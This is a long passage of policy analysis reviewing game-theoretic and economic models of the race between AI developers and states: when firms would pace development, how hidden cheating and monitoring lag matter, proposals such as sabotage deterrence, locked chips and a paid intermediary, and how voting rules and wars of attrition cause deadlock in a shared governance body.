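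For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas imply two cutoffs, which it plots but doesn't give as numbers. If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, there are two equilibria, one where both states race and one where both pause, as in the Stag Hunt. Above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. If the winner's advantage is only 70% as large, the cutoffs fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

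When one state is far enough ahead, there is a range of costs in which it pauses while the laggard races, because the leader has room to be cautious and the laggard sees racing as its only chance. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". It implies that a leader's example may not be enough to make its rival hold back.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that fear of losing control is growing, and cite open letters, polls and the creation of government safety institutes since 2023. These are weak evidence of how much a government would give up. The same American government that discussed AI safety with China in 2026 also rejected "globalist" regulation.

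These models mostly share the same logic but differ on magnitudes. Restraint becomes possible when the shared danger is large compared with the private prize. For states, the danger can be many times larger than the prize, since it may include everyone's death. A company that cares only about profit has much less to lose, because it can lose no more than its profits. In these models, that should push companies toward racing. In the most detailed recent model, however, even these companies might hold back.

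### Two firms and a moving safety line

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-maximizing firms would slow down without government intervention. In their model, two firms each choose a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of all its past development.

A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The frontier is the leading firm's capability. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or the rate at which disaster arrives, stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold. If the firms pause above the threshold, the danger remains until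 the threshold catches up with the capability that already exists.

Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r. Development costs nothing, so a firm slows down only to avoid disaster or to keep a bargain.

If both firms pace, they stay exactly on the safety threshold and advance at speed g, whereas if both race, they advance at speed 1 and move further and further past the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh compare the two using the effective hazard, the constant hazard at which a race starting from the threshold would have the same value as it does under the actual risk, which may rise.

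Two cutoffs then decide what can happen.

- **(1 − g)(α − β)** is the extra profit growth that both firms gain by racing together instead of pacing together. If the effective hazard is lower than this, a joint race is worth more than joint pacing. Racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium of the type they study keeps the firms pacing forever from a tie on the threshold.
- **(1 − g)α** is the growth that one firm gives up by slowing from 1 to g when its rival's speed doesn't respond. If the effective hazard is higher than this, a leader facing a rival that always races would gain by pacing for a while on the threshold. Universal racing is then no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is.
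- Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

In this type of equilibrium, each firm's choice depends only on current capabilities and the safety threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also allow strategies that depend on the whole history. Even then, firms that both start at the threshold race in every equilibrium if the risk is low and they discount the future heavily enough.

One of their numerical examples sets α at 2, β at 1, r at 3 and g at 0.5, with an effective hazard of 0.9. Their hazard rises with distance from the threshold, but a constant hazard of 0.9 gives a race from the threshold the same value and simplifies the arithmetic. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0, so both outcomes are possible.

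Each firm discounts its profits at a rate of 3. When both firms pace, profits grow at 0.5, so their present value is 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.400 times the current rate of profit. When both race, profits grow at 1, but the hazard of 0.9 acts like extra discounting, so the present value is 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or 0.345 times the current rate of profit. Both firms would be about 16% better off pacing, but they could keep racing forever because neither would want to switch alone.

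Fudenberg and Koh's profit formula makes it possible to sort their regions into the four games, though they don't do so themselves. Suppose each firm had to choose between pacing speed and full speed at the start and keep to that speed forever. The table gives one firm's payoff from each combination of speeds at three constant hazards, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Hazard | Race alone | Both race | Both pace | Pace alone | Payoff order |
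|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.556 | 0.435 | 0.400 | 0.303 | Deadlock game |
| 0.9 | 0.417 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.256 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 1.2 | 0.370 | 0.313 | 0.400 | 0.238 | Stag Hunt |

Disagreement over which game developers are in can therefore be disagreement over one number, the hazard. At a hazard of 0.9, firms that couldn't react to each other would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. But these firms watch each other and can respond at once. A firm that starts racing would get 0.417 only if its rival kept pacing. Because the rival races too, the firm gets 0.345 instead of the 0.400 it would have had if both had kept pacing. Each firm's readiness to race deters the other from starting, so nobody outside the two firms has to mediate, vote or punish.

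This makes durable restraint without a mediator possible in principle, but not necessarily likely, because the model doesn't determine which of the two equilibria the firms will reach. If they are already racing and expect the race to continue, racing is as self-sustaining as restraint. In that case, a mediator could matter a great deal at the start, by getting both firms to switch to restraint together, and then become unnecessary.

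Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all favor pacing. Faster safety research makes racing less attractive, mainly because firms that stay on the threshold can grow almost as fast as firms that race. But Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances at almost the maximum speed of development.

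### Why slowing down alone fails

Between the two cutoffs, even a firm that sincerely prefers joint pacing would refuse Sacks's challenge to slow down alone if it expected its rival to keep racing.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a leader on the safety threshold, at a capability of 0.20, and a follower at 0.10. Suppose the follower will race whatever happens. If the leader paces until the follower catches up, it gets 0.2 time units without risk but loses its entire lead. Both then race, with the same danger as before. This plan is worth 0.3396 to the leader per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing immediately.

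The gap is small, about 1.5%, so a leader that cared even modestly about the public might slow down anyway. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted the harm to society. But the slowdown would only delay the race, because the follower has no reason to stop once it catches up.

The same first step works against a rival that is willing to pace. The leader moves along the threshold, the follower races until it catches up, and both then pace permanently. The leader gives up its head start, so if Anthropic were ahead and wanted to pace with Meta on these terms, it would first have to let Meta catch up. If safety is too far behind at the outset, the leader races forever even under the strategies that support pacing, because waiting would be dangerous and cost too much profit.

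### How long cheating can stay hidden

Firms in the basic model see each other's capability at every moment. Real developers keep new models internal for some time before release, so rivals learn about them late. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag, L, during which a new model stays hidden. The model then becomes public and starts to earn profits and create risk.

A firm that secretly races moves faster than its rival for the whole lag L. By the time the rival finds out and starts to race as well, the cheating firm has a lead of (1 − g)L that the rival can't close. In the middle region, pacing can last only if the value of cheating this way, which Fudenberg and Koh call B(L), is no larger than the value of pacing, P(0).

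With the numbers from the example and a constant hazard of 0.9, the value of cheating works out as:

B(L) = 0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L)

If the rival responds with no lag, cheating is worth 0.345, the same as a joint race. As the lag grows, the value of cheating approaches the 0.417 that a firm would earn if its rival never responded. It equals the value of pacing, 0.400, at a lag of about 0.61 time units, a figure that was calculated from the paper's formula and doesn't appear in the paper. A lag of that length gives the cheating firm a lead that raises its profits by about 36% for as long as the ensuing race lasts.

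Converting the longest tolerable lag of 0.61 units into months requires fixing the length of a unit. If a firm discounted profits at 30% a year, one unit would be ten years and the longest tolerable lag about six years, but the hazard would then be only 9% a year. The way this limit changes with the hazard is more informative. It falls to about 0.35 units at a hazard of 0.8 and to only 0.09 at 0.6. Monitoring matters most to firms that see a moderate danger, because no lag is tolerable at or below the lower cutoff and pacing can survive any lag above the upper one.

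Embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by revealing internal progress before release, and Fudenberg and Koh give METR as an example of an organization that might do this. The benefit depends on the rival seeing and believing the findings, so reports that stay within one bloc wouldn't shorten the lag for the other.

However, according to Roussel and colleagues, the 2016 model showed that teams may take more risks when they know too much about a rival's progress. This differs from Fudenberg and Koh's result largely because teams in the 2016 model choose their safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they learn, so the prospect of discovery deters cheating. A monitoring scheme might therefore do better to reveal whether a rival is keeping to the agreed pace than to reveal exactly how good its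 models are.

### What the two players leave out

Each player in Fudenberg and Koh's model is a single firm, whereas a bloc has to get its members to follow its decisions. In the simplest strategy that sustains pacing, both sides race forever after either side departs from it, so one disobedient company could end everyone else's restraint. The threat of a race is also a weaker deterrent inside a bloc, because the company that gains from cheating shares the punishment with partners who gained nothing.

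A third firm makes restraint harder to sustain, even if the blocs are disciplined. Two companies that hold back together can punish each other for speeding up, but they may both have to speed up if an outsider starts to race. Roussel and colleagues expect additional players to shrink the range of conditions in which a pause is rational, although they haven't extended their model to test this.

The largest omission may be disagreement about risk. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard and agree on it. If one firm instead believed the hazard was 0.9 and the other believed it was 0.3, then with the example's numbers the worried firm would prefer joint pacing and the confident one would prefer a joint race. Both firms must prefer pacing for it to happen, so the confident firm's belief is enough to prevent it. The worried firm might try to persuade its rival with evidence, but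 the rival knows that the worried firm would gain from exaggerating. Experimenters have studied the related problem of players who don't know exactly where a dangerous threshold lies.

The model also assumes that the safety threshold rises on its own. Real firms can move researchers between safety and capability work, so pacing could speed up safety research and become easier to sustain, or a firm could cheat by neglecting that research. In the version with a lag, hidden AI models are harmless until deployment, whereas a real one can do damage during training or testing, which would make quick detection more valuable than calculated.

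### Sabotage, locked chips and a paid intermediary

Three groups of proposals would change the game by reducing what a side gains from racing or loses by holding back. All are meant to work without a neutral power that both sides must obey.

The harshest proposal for discouraging a race is deterrence by sabotage. In a 2025 strategy paper, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (now at Meta) called it "mutual assured AI malfunction". As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, any state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to wreck the project by covert sabotage, cyberattack or, as a last resort, a physical strike. Racing alone would then lose most of its appeal. Because the threat changes the payoffs, it could in principle restrain even states in a Deadlock game. The strategy is meant for states such as the United States and China, since a company that attacked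 a competitor's data center would be committing a crime.

The weak point of deterring forbidden AI training by threatening to attack it is escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect important AI projects to become better defended against hackers and spies. If the milder attacks stop working, only missiles are left, and a state might fire them because it wrongly believes that a data center is training a forbidden model. The threat also works only if every relevant government understands and believes it. Even a successful regime would probably be temporary, because better algorithms and chips gradually reduce the need for the huge data centers that make good targets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't reject the idea, since an unrestricted race could also lead to war, and they can't say which is more dangerous.

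Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose building a monitor into AI chips. A small security processor would prove what the chip had been used for or stop it from running forbidden work. They aim to reduce what a bloc gains by breaking an agreement first.

Aarne and Petrie give continued cooperation a value of 1, winning a race a value of 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe a value of 0. If a race has a 10% chance of catastrophe, breaking the agreement is worthwhile only if the first bloc to do so has more than a 74% chance of winning the race that follows, since 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.74 is about 1. Detecting the breach quickly would keep that chance closer to 50%. If winning were worth 2, a 56% chance would be enough. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to other humans than be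 destroyed, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting than it is under these values.

In the version of the design that suits a world of two blocs especially well, each bloc would make its own security processor. Every chip would carry both processors and would lock if their outputs didn't match. Neither bloc would have to trust the other's processor, but both would have to trust the casing that protects the comparison. Aarne and Petrie suggest that several casings from different blocs, one inside another, might make that trust possible.

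If chips only report violations, each bloc keeps a large stock of unrestricted computing power, so the discovery of cheating could set off a very sudden race. Chips that block violations avoid this, but a bloc that finds a secret flaw can unlock its own chips while its rival's stay locked, and it gains more from doing so when the controls look safer.

The third proposal is a paid go-between. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, imagines an intermediary that helps AI laboratories share computing power, data and research results. Such deals would be useful to them but would also bring dangerous AI closer. The intermediary therefore charges a fee equal to the expected harm from the speedup and spends it on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. ("Pigouvian" refers to a tax set at the cost that an activity imposes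 on others.)

Kapelko starts from a model with a "Suicide Region", in which a firm deploys its AI to avoid coming second even though the risk of disaster makes the expected value of deployment negative. Alignment research shrinks this region. Kapelko proves that, under his assumptions, a steady flow of deals arranged by an intermediary eliminates it in finite time. Laboratories take part voluntarily because the intermediary's fee is lower than both the cost of arranging a deal themselves and what the deal earns them. The intermediary can exclude laboratories that later bypass it.

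Kapelko's proof depends on the money improving safety without also improving capabilities, but much alignment research improves both. He shows that if the money improves capabilities too much, arranging more deals won't make the scheme work, because each deal speeds up the race more than it improves safety.

The intermediary's fee rises with the size of the possible disaster, but a laboratory will pay no more than its profit from the deal. Kapelko assumes that large laboratories would gain far more than any reasonable fee. But if the possible disaster is very large compared with the companies' value, any fee high enough to cover the harm would drive them away. Members of hostile blocs might also make deals only within their own bloc. The intermediary would then strengthen each bloc without giving either a reason to trust the other.

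## Models of deadlock inside a shared body

A body that contains both blocs can fail to govern because it never adopts any rules. Whether a bloc blocks a rule depends on its share of the vote and its preferences. Even if each bloc would rather accept the other's rules than have none, both may wait years for the other to give in.

### How many votes it takes to block

If a rule needs 75% of the votes, any camp with more than 25% can block everything.

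| Split of votes | Simple majority | 75% rule |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | The larger camp passes whatever it likes | Each camp can block the other, and neither can pass a rule alone |
| 45/35/20 | Any two groups can pass a rule, so the 20% group decides when the two camps disagree | Only the two camps together can pass a rule |

The 20% group is a tie-breaker under a simple majority but not under the 75% rule, where it can bring the larger camp only to 65% and the smaller one to 55%. It would decide the outcome if the opposing camp were smaller, as in a 55/25/20 split, where the largest camp and the middle group together hold exactly 75%. But to be able to make either camp win, the middle group would need at least half of all votes, because neither camp could hold more than 25%. Under a simple majority, 2% would be enough between two camps of 49%.

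The middle group still has some influence under the 75% rule because its support reduces the number of defectors a camp needs. In the 45/35/20 split, the largest camp is 30 points short on its own and 10 points short with the middle group's support.

Lowering the threshold would prevent this kind of deadlock, but it might not produce restraint. Members can leave a voluntary body, so a 60% camp that outvotes the other 40% may end up with a rule that binds only itself. Industry standards bodies have the same problem and usually seek broad agreement. The software consortium OASIS, for example, approved a proposal only if two-thirds of its members voted for it and no more than a quarter objected (Farrell and Simcoe 2009, *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*).

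### What both blocs would accept

In the 60/40 split under a 75% rule, both camps are veto players. In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995), the political scientist George Tsebelis argues that government policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move apart, and as the members of each one agree more closely with one another. Two disciplined blocs are therefore more likely to deadlock than two internally divided ones, whose members an opponent might win over separately.

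Suppose a body has to choose a speed of AI development between 0 (a halt) and 100 (full speed). A worried bloc wants 30 and a confident bloc wants 90. Each prefers outcomes closer to the speed it wants, and both must agree to any change from the default.

| Default outcome | The worried bloc accepts | The confident bloc accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed (100) | Anything slower | 80 to 100 | 80 to 100 |
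| Halt (0) | 0 to 60 | Anything faster | 0 to 60 |

The two ranges in the last column don't overlap, so any deal possible under one default is impossible under the other. Whoever writes the default into the charter may therefore have more influence over the pace than anyone who votes later.

If the confident bloc wanted 100 instead of 90, no deal could replace a full-speed default and the race would continue, while a halt would be just as fixed if the worried bloc wanted 0. Deadlock can likewise keep public deficits either high or low. In *Veto Players* (2002), Tsebelis argues that divided governments preserve whatever deficits a country is used to, high in Italy and low in Switzerland, and he rejects the common claim that they cause deficits.

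The outcome also depends on who makes the proposals. Under the full-speed default, the confident bloc would propose 90 and the worried bloc about 80, the slowest speed its opponent would accept. Under the halt default, the worried bloc would propose 30 and the confident bloc about 60. A neutral chair who controlled the proposals could therefore affect the pace without having a vote. But this power shrinks as the range of deals both blocs would accept narrows, and it disappears if no such deal exists.

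Most rules have several parts, so it matters which direction each bloc wants to move them. Suppose a rule sets both the length of testing and the size of penalties, and the two blocs' preferred rules are equally far from the default. If both blocs prefer the same rule, each accepts everything the other accepts. If they want to move at right angles to each other, the geometry of Tsebelis's model implies that only about 18% of the rules acceptable to one bloc are acceptable to the other. The share falls to about 6% at an angle of 120 degrees, and to zero if they want to move in opposite directions.

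Adding a moderate third party with a veto wouldn't break the deadlock. Suppose a third member of the body wants a speed of 60. Under a full-speed default it accepts anything from 20 to 100, which includes every deal that both blocs accept. Under a halt default it accepts all the deals that both blocs accept, and others too. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, proves in general that adding a veto player whose position lies between those of the others changes nothing. A moderate can break a deadlock only if it can replace one of the blocs in a winning majority, which the 75% rule often prevents.

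Changing the voting rule can have large effects. Before the Single European Act took effect in 1987, European governments in the Council of Ministers normally decided by unanimity, which gave each of them a veto. Tsebelis reports that after they began to use qualified majorities, they passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. The new rule probably wasn't the only cause, since the same governments had also agreed that they wanted a single market. Two hostile blocs of AI developers would have to agree to give up their vetoes before they had agreed on anything else.

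A deadlock can also end because the default gets worse. If better chips raised full speed from 100 to 120, a confident bloc that still wanted 90 would accept anything from 60 upward. The worried bloc could then get a much slower pace without changing anyone's mind, but not if the confident bloc's preferred speed rose along with the technology.

### Waiting for the other side to give in

Tsebelis's theory identifies the deals that both sides would accept, but not how long the sides will take to choose one. Suppose each bloc has written a rulebook and prefers its own, but would accept the other's rather than have none. If they can't compromise, each may wait for the other to give in, which makes their dispute a war of attrition.

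In the simplest version, the two rulebooks are known to be equally good. When the body adopts one, the bloc that wrote it gets a payoff w and the bloc that gave in gets a smaller payoff l. Both get nothing until then, and both discount the future at rate r. Suppose each bloc gives in at a constant rate λ, so its chance of giving in during a short time dt is λ·dt.

1. A bloc that gives in now gets l.
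2. Waiting for a time dt costs the bloc r·l·dt, because it delays that payoff.
3. Waiting also brings a chance of λ·dt that the other bloc gives in, which would raise the payoff from l to w. This chance is worth λ(w − l)·dt.
4. If the cost of waiting were larger than the gain, both blocs would give in at once. If it were smaller, neither would give in. In a symmetric equilibrium the two are equal, so λ = r·l/(w − l).
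5. Since either bloc may give in first, the dispute ends at rate 2λ. The expected delay is 1/(2λ), or (w − l)/(2·r·l).

With w at 10 and r at 0.1 per year, the payoff for giving in has a large effect:

| Payoff for giving in (l) | Expected delay | What each bloc expects from waiting | What each expects from an immediate coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.3 years | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 20 years | 2 | 6 |
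| 0 | Neither ever gives in | 0 | 5 |

Each bloc is willing to give in at the start and take l, so it expects only l from the contest. The delay cancels out the whole benefit of possibly winning. A coin toss would give each bloc an even chance of w or l with no delay, which is worth (w + l)/2. If w is 10, waiting destroys a quarter of the blocs' joint value compared with a coin toss when l is 6, and two-thirds when l is 2.

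In a deadlock of this kind, the blocs give in at a constant rate, so the expected further delay does not shrink as the stalemate goes on. With l at 6, it is still 3.3 years after five years of stalemate.

Deadlock is more worrying if the default is a dangerous race. Suppose that, until the blocs agree, a disaster that would leave both with nothing has a hazard rate of 5% a year, and that adopting either rulebook removes this risk. Delay is then more dangerous, so each bloc gives in faster, at a rate of (r + 0.05)·l/(w − l). Even so, the chance that disaster comes before agreement is 10% when l is 6 and 40% when l is 2.

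Other equilibria involve no delay, because one bloc never gives in and so the other gives in at once. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that this is likely when everyone already expects a particular company to set the standard, as they may once have expected of IBM in computing. No AI developer had that position in 2026.

The assumption that both blocs want some rulebook is less certain. Zuckerberg opposed coordinated pacing altogether, so Meta might prefer a body that adopts nothing to one that adopts Anthropic's rules. A bloc with that preference isn't in a war of attrition, because it loses nothing from delay.

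The blocs may also be able to act outside the body. Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compared a committee with a market in which one company commits to a technology and hopes that others will follow. The committee was slower but more likely to produce a common standard, and it did better overall, even allowing for the delay. It did better still if companies could also commit on their own.

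Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar by planning a standards authority without Meta. But Farrell and Saloner studied compatibility standards, where a company follows because its products are worth more if they work with everyone else's. A company that stays out of a slowdown may gain customers from those that joined it, so a company that slows down first is less likely to attract followers.

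### What waiting can reveal

The coin toss is always better than waiting in this simplest version because the two rulebooks are equally good. If one is better, waiting may be worthwhile. In Farrell and Simcoe's 2012 article, two companies each know the quality of their own proposal but not of their rival's. Each unit of quality in the adopted proposal is worth W to its sponsor and a smaller amount, L, to the company that gives in.

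A company's payoff from giving in depends only on its rival's proposal, but its payoff from winning depends on its own proposal. The company with the better proposal therefore has more to gain from holding out. In the symmetric equilibrium, it always waits longer, so the body adopts the better proposal.

How long this selection takes depends on vested interest, v, which Farrell and Simcoe define as (W − L)/L. When v is close to zero, companies hardly care whose proposal wins, and the sponsor of the weaker one gives in almost immediately. As v grows, companies fight for longer over proposals that may differ very little. The worst case is two good proposals, because both sponsors hold out for a long time and the body gains little from finding out which is slightly better.

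More frequent meetings don't solve this problem, because companies learn about each other's proposals from the cost each is willing to bear. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, reported in 1994 that it had cut the time for approving and publishing standards by 60%, but that drafting time had stayed substantially the same. This fits the model, although hard technical work could also explain the slow drafting. Farrell and Simcoe also cite a study by Simcoe in which several measures of vested interest were correlated with slower decisions at the Internet Engineering Task Force.

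### A neutral player who knows nothing about the proposals

Farrell and Simcoe then add a neutral player who can't judge the proposals but can end the contest at any time by picking one at random. This player should let the contest continue while waiting is likely to eliminate a poor proposal, and end it once both proposals are probably good.

Waiting is worthwhile for the neutral player as long as the average quality of the proposals that could still be in the contest is more than 1 + v times the quality of the weakest of them. For many common distributions of quality, there is a single best moment to stop waiting, and it comes earlier when vested interest is stronger.

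The paper doesn't give a numerical example, but its formulas can be used to compare the three methods. In the table, quality is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, W is 10, and the discount rate is again 10% a year. The numbers are what each company can expect before it knows the quality of its own proposal.

| L | Waiting until one gives in | Immediate coin toss | Neutral player steps in at the best moment |
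|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.55 | 4.00 | 4.72 (after 1.4 years) |
| 2 | 2.22 | 3.00 | 3.16 (after 6 months) |

Waiting beats the coin toss when vested interest is weak, because the better proposal is worth a moderate delay, but the coin toss does better when vested interest is strong. The neutral player does better than either method in both cases, but only slightly better than the coin toss when L is 2. At that value, the companies are still deadlocked after six months about 79% of the time, and the neutral player has to choose. When L is 6, this happens only about a third of the time.

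Farrell and Simcoe show that companies can keep giving in even when they expect a coin toss, if the neutral player steps in at the best moment. A company with a weak proposal can infer that a rival still holding out probably has a much better one. It would rather share in the success of that proposal than risk winning with its own. A later deadline works less well, because some companies that would otherwise have given in wait for the toss. Announcing an earlier deadline may not be credible, since the neutral player would be tempted to wait a little longer when the time came.

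The neutral player also gives companies more reason to improve their proposals than an open-ended contest does, because a company benefits from an improvement only if its proposal wins, and benefits more if it wins sooner. An immediate coin toss gives an equal or stronger incentive for the same reason, but it doesn't eliminate bad proposals, and Farrell and Simcoe warn that a formal rule of random choice could encourage companies to submit them.

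Several kinds of actor could break a deadlock between AI developers, because doing so requires little technical knowledge. A government could set a deadline and promise to choose if the developers hadn't agreed by then. A shared body could give a deciding vote to members who favor neither bloc, and Farrell and Simcoe note that many standards bodies encourage neutral parties to take part. A large enough customer could have the same effect by starting to use one rulebook without the body's approval. None of these actors would need the close relationships with developers that made critics doubt the independence of METR and Redwood Research, but each would need both blocs to believe it was neutral.

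Timing is a harder problem, because both companies may prefer a neutral tie-breaker before they know how good their proposals are, but afterwards the one with the better proposal wants a longer contest. Two blocs that already have firm views about pacing may have missed the best time to agree on a tie-breaker. A third bloc with its own rulebook would make matters worse, since two blocs would have to give in before the body could decide. Farrell and Simcoe find that each bloc would still hold out as long as in a two-way contest.

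For AI, the most doubtful assumption is that the side with the better proposal waits longer. Farrell and Simcoe say their result may be optimistic, since a company may be willing to wait for reasons unrelated to quality. They mention that small firms often want a standard more than large ones do, which would favor large firms' proposals. In a race, the bloc that fears disaster least can wait the longest, even if it is wrong about the danger. If the default is a halt, the company with the most cash can wait the longest. Delay would then favor the confident or the wealthy, so a neutral player would lose little by ending it early.

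### Payments and compromise

These models of waiting assume that the blocs can't pay each other or compromise. If they could, many deadlocks would end quickly. With w at 10 and l at 2, the winner could pay the loser 4, leaving each with 6. Each would then do equally well under either rulebook, so neither would have a reason to wait.

Farrell and Simcoe give several reasons why companies in standards bodies seldom use payments or vote trades to end a deadlock. Payments between competitors could raise antitrust problems, especially when customers aren't part of the negotiations. They could also attract weak proposals from companies that hope to be paid to withdraw them. Trading votes on one standard for votes on another avoids cash, but the company that gets the vote it wants first may not return the favor.

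All of these obstacles apply to AI developers. Gomez called the leading laboratories a cartel even before any of them had paid a rival to accept a rule. But developers can also trade things that don't look like bribes, such as a slower phase-in or support for the same liability law. If the body adopts both halves of a trade as a single package, neither side risks the other failing to return the favor.

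Compromise is more common in practice than the models assume. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes how a contest between two 56K modem designs ended with a standard that used parts of both. In their earlier article, Farrell and Simcoe report that the committee for another modem standard, V.42, broke an impasse by including both competing protocols. They also describe an ultrawideband wireless committee that failed to reach a compromise and disbanded after three years.

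Some AI rules are easy to compromise on. If one bloc wants sixty days of testing and the other wants thirty, they can agree on forty-five. It is harder to find a midpoint between admitting embedded evaluators and keeping them out.

The solution used for the V.42 modem standard, including both protocols, would be risky for safety rules. Including both makes a modem standard more useful because a modem that supports two protocols can communicate with more machines. If a safety standard let each developer choose between a strict rule and a lenient one, many would choose the lenient one, and competition would put pressure on the rest to follow. The body would have ended its deadlock, but developers might be no more restrained than before.

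### Reforms that everyone knows are coming

Governments sometimes let debt and inflation grow for years even though everyone agrees that taxes must eventually rise. In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (working paper 1989, journal article 1991), Alesina and Drazen explain the delay as a war of attrition over who will pay.

In one model, two groups suffer from inflation and other wasteful ways of financing the government until one gives in and agrees to pay more than half of the new taxes. Each group knows how much the delay hurts itself but not how much it hurts the other. A group gives in when the harm from waiting another moment equals the chance that its rival will give in during that moment, multiplied by the taxes it would then avoid.

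Delay requires uncertainty about which group suffers more. If everyone knew, the group that suffers more would have no hope of outlasting the other and would give in immediately. Reform also comes later, on average, the more unequally the final burden will be split. If the split will be even, reform is immediate because neither group gains by waiting.

Farrell and Simcoe's model favors the better proposal, while the group that suffers less from delay has the advantage in Alesina and Drazen's. If AI developers race when they fail to agree, the bloc that worries more about the race would give in. It might accept its opponent's weak rules because it prefers them to none. Convincing others that it is truly frightened could help it win allies, but would also give its opponent a reason to hold out.

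Alesina and Drazen also find that anything that makes delay less painful tends to prolong it. Their example is indexation, which protects people from inflation by making payments rise automatically with prices. The White House accord could have a similar effect on AI developers. If internal controls and auditors make the race feel safer, both blocs have less reason to accept a binding rule. But the accord may also reduce the actual danger, so this effect doesn't make it a mistake.

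Alesina and Drazen illustrate the model with several historical cases. France stabilized its finances in 1926 with a program much like one that had failed in 1924. Israel's successful 1985 program included many measures its government had previously rejected. In both countries, time seems to have made the old terms acceptable. But Alesina and Drazen chose these cases to motivate the model, not to test it, and other changes could explain the same events.

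The French and Italian stabilizations of the 1920s coincided with the political right's consolidation of power, and workers bore much of the cost. Britain acted quickly after the First World War because the Conservatives already dominated its politics. In these cases one side became strong enough to impose its terms, so no neutral party had to break a tie. AI developers have no election to settle their disputes, but one company might gain such a large lead that the others accept its rules.

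An outside shock can also end the waiting. Alesina and Drazen note that aid or intervention from abroad may lead one side to give in quickly. If both sides expect the shock, they may put off any concession until it arrives. An AI accident could force a similar agreement, but developers who expect an accident to settle their dispute have less reason to settle it beforehand. The accident might also be too large to recover from, whereas a country can usually recover from high inflation.

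## Network and statistical studies of two-bloc systems

Models of racing and deadlock assume two sides and don't explain why rivals would form two instead of three or none. Network researchers have worked on that question since the 1950s, and political scientists have tested whether states that form two camps fight more than states that don't.

### Triangles of friends and enemies

In the simplest theory, every pair in a group is either friendly or hostile. A triangle of three members is balanced if it has either no hostile ties or two. Three mutual friends are balanced, and so are two friends who share an enemy. A triangle with one hostile tie is unbalanced because one member has two friends who are enemies. A triangle with three hostile ties is also unbalanced, because any two members have a reason to team up against the third. A network has structural balance if all its triangles are balanced.

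The psychologist Fritz Heider, who proposed balance theory, was interested in the tension people feel when their friends disagree. Companies may have practical reasons to act as if they felt this tension. For example, a developer might refuse to share safety findings with a partner that also works closely with the developer's opponent in a lawsuit.

In 1956, Dorwin Cartwright and Frank Harary showed that if every pair has a tie, a balanced network can take only two forms. Either everyone is friends, or there are two groups that are friendly inside and hostile to each other. Traag, Doreian and Mrvar (2018), in *Partitioning signed networks*, give a short proof:

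1. Pick any member and put it in a group with all its friends. Everyone else is its enemy and goes into a second group.
2. Two members of the first group are both friends with the chosen member. If they were enemies, their triangle would have exactly one hostile tie, so they must be friends.
3. Two members of the second group are both enemies of the chosen member. If they were also enemies of each other, their triangle would have three hostile ties, so they must be friends.
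4. A member of the first group and a member of the second form a triangle with the chosen member that already has one friendly and one hostile tie. The remaining tie must be hostile.

If the second group is empty, everyone is friends. Otherwise there are two hostile camps.

Six companies have 15 ties between them. If each tie is either friendly or hostile, there are 32,768 possible patterns. Only 32 of these are balanced, and 31 of those 32 have two hostile camps.

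The theory implies that the process that produces two blocs would also remove the actors who could mediate between them. A mediator needs tolerable relations with two sides that are hostile to each other, which puts it in a triangle with exactly one hostile tie. The theory counts such a triangle as unbalanced. If members do try to get rid of unbalanced triangles, a mediator will be under pressure to reconcile the two sides or join one of them.

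James Davis proposed a weaker version of the theory in which three mutual enemies count as balanced, so a network can have three or more hostile camps. The mediator's triangle is the only kind that is still unbalanced in this version.

### A triangle of AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI are planning a standards body together, Amodei and SpaceXAI's Musk agree about pace, and Musk is suing OpenAI. If cooperation and agreement count as friendly and a lawsuit counts as hostile, the triangle has one hostile tie and Anthropic is in the mediator's position. Flipping any of the three ties would balance it:

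- Musk and OpenAI could settle, which would leave three friends.
- Anthropic could fall out with SpaceXAI, perhaps over the standards body, of which Musk is wary. Anthropic and OpenAI would then share an opponent.
- Anthropic could fall out with OpenAI, its closest competitor in many markets, and end up on Musk's side.

This coding is only illustrative, and other reasonable codings give different answers.

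| What the ties record | Anthropic–OpenAI | Anthropic–SpaceXAI | OpenAI–SpaceXAI | Balanced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on a slower pace | Friendly | Friendly | Friendly | Yes |
| Agreement on the standards body | Friendly | Hostile | Hostile | Yes |
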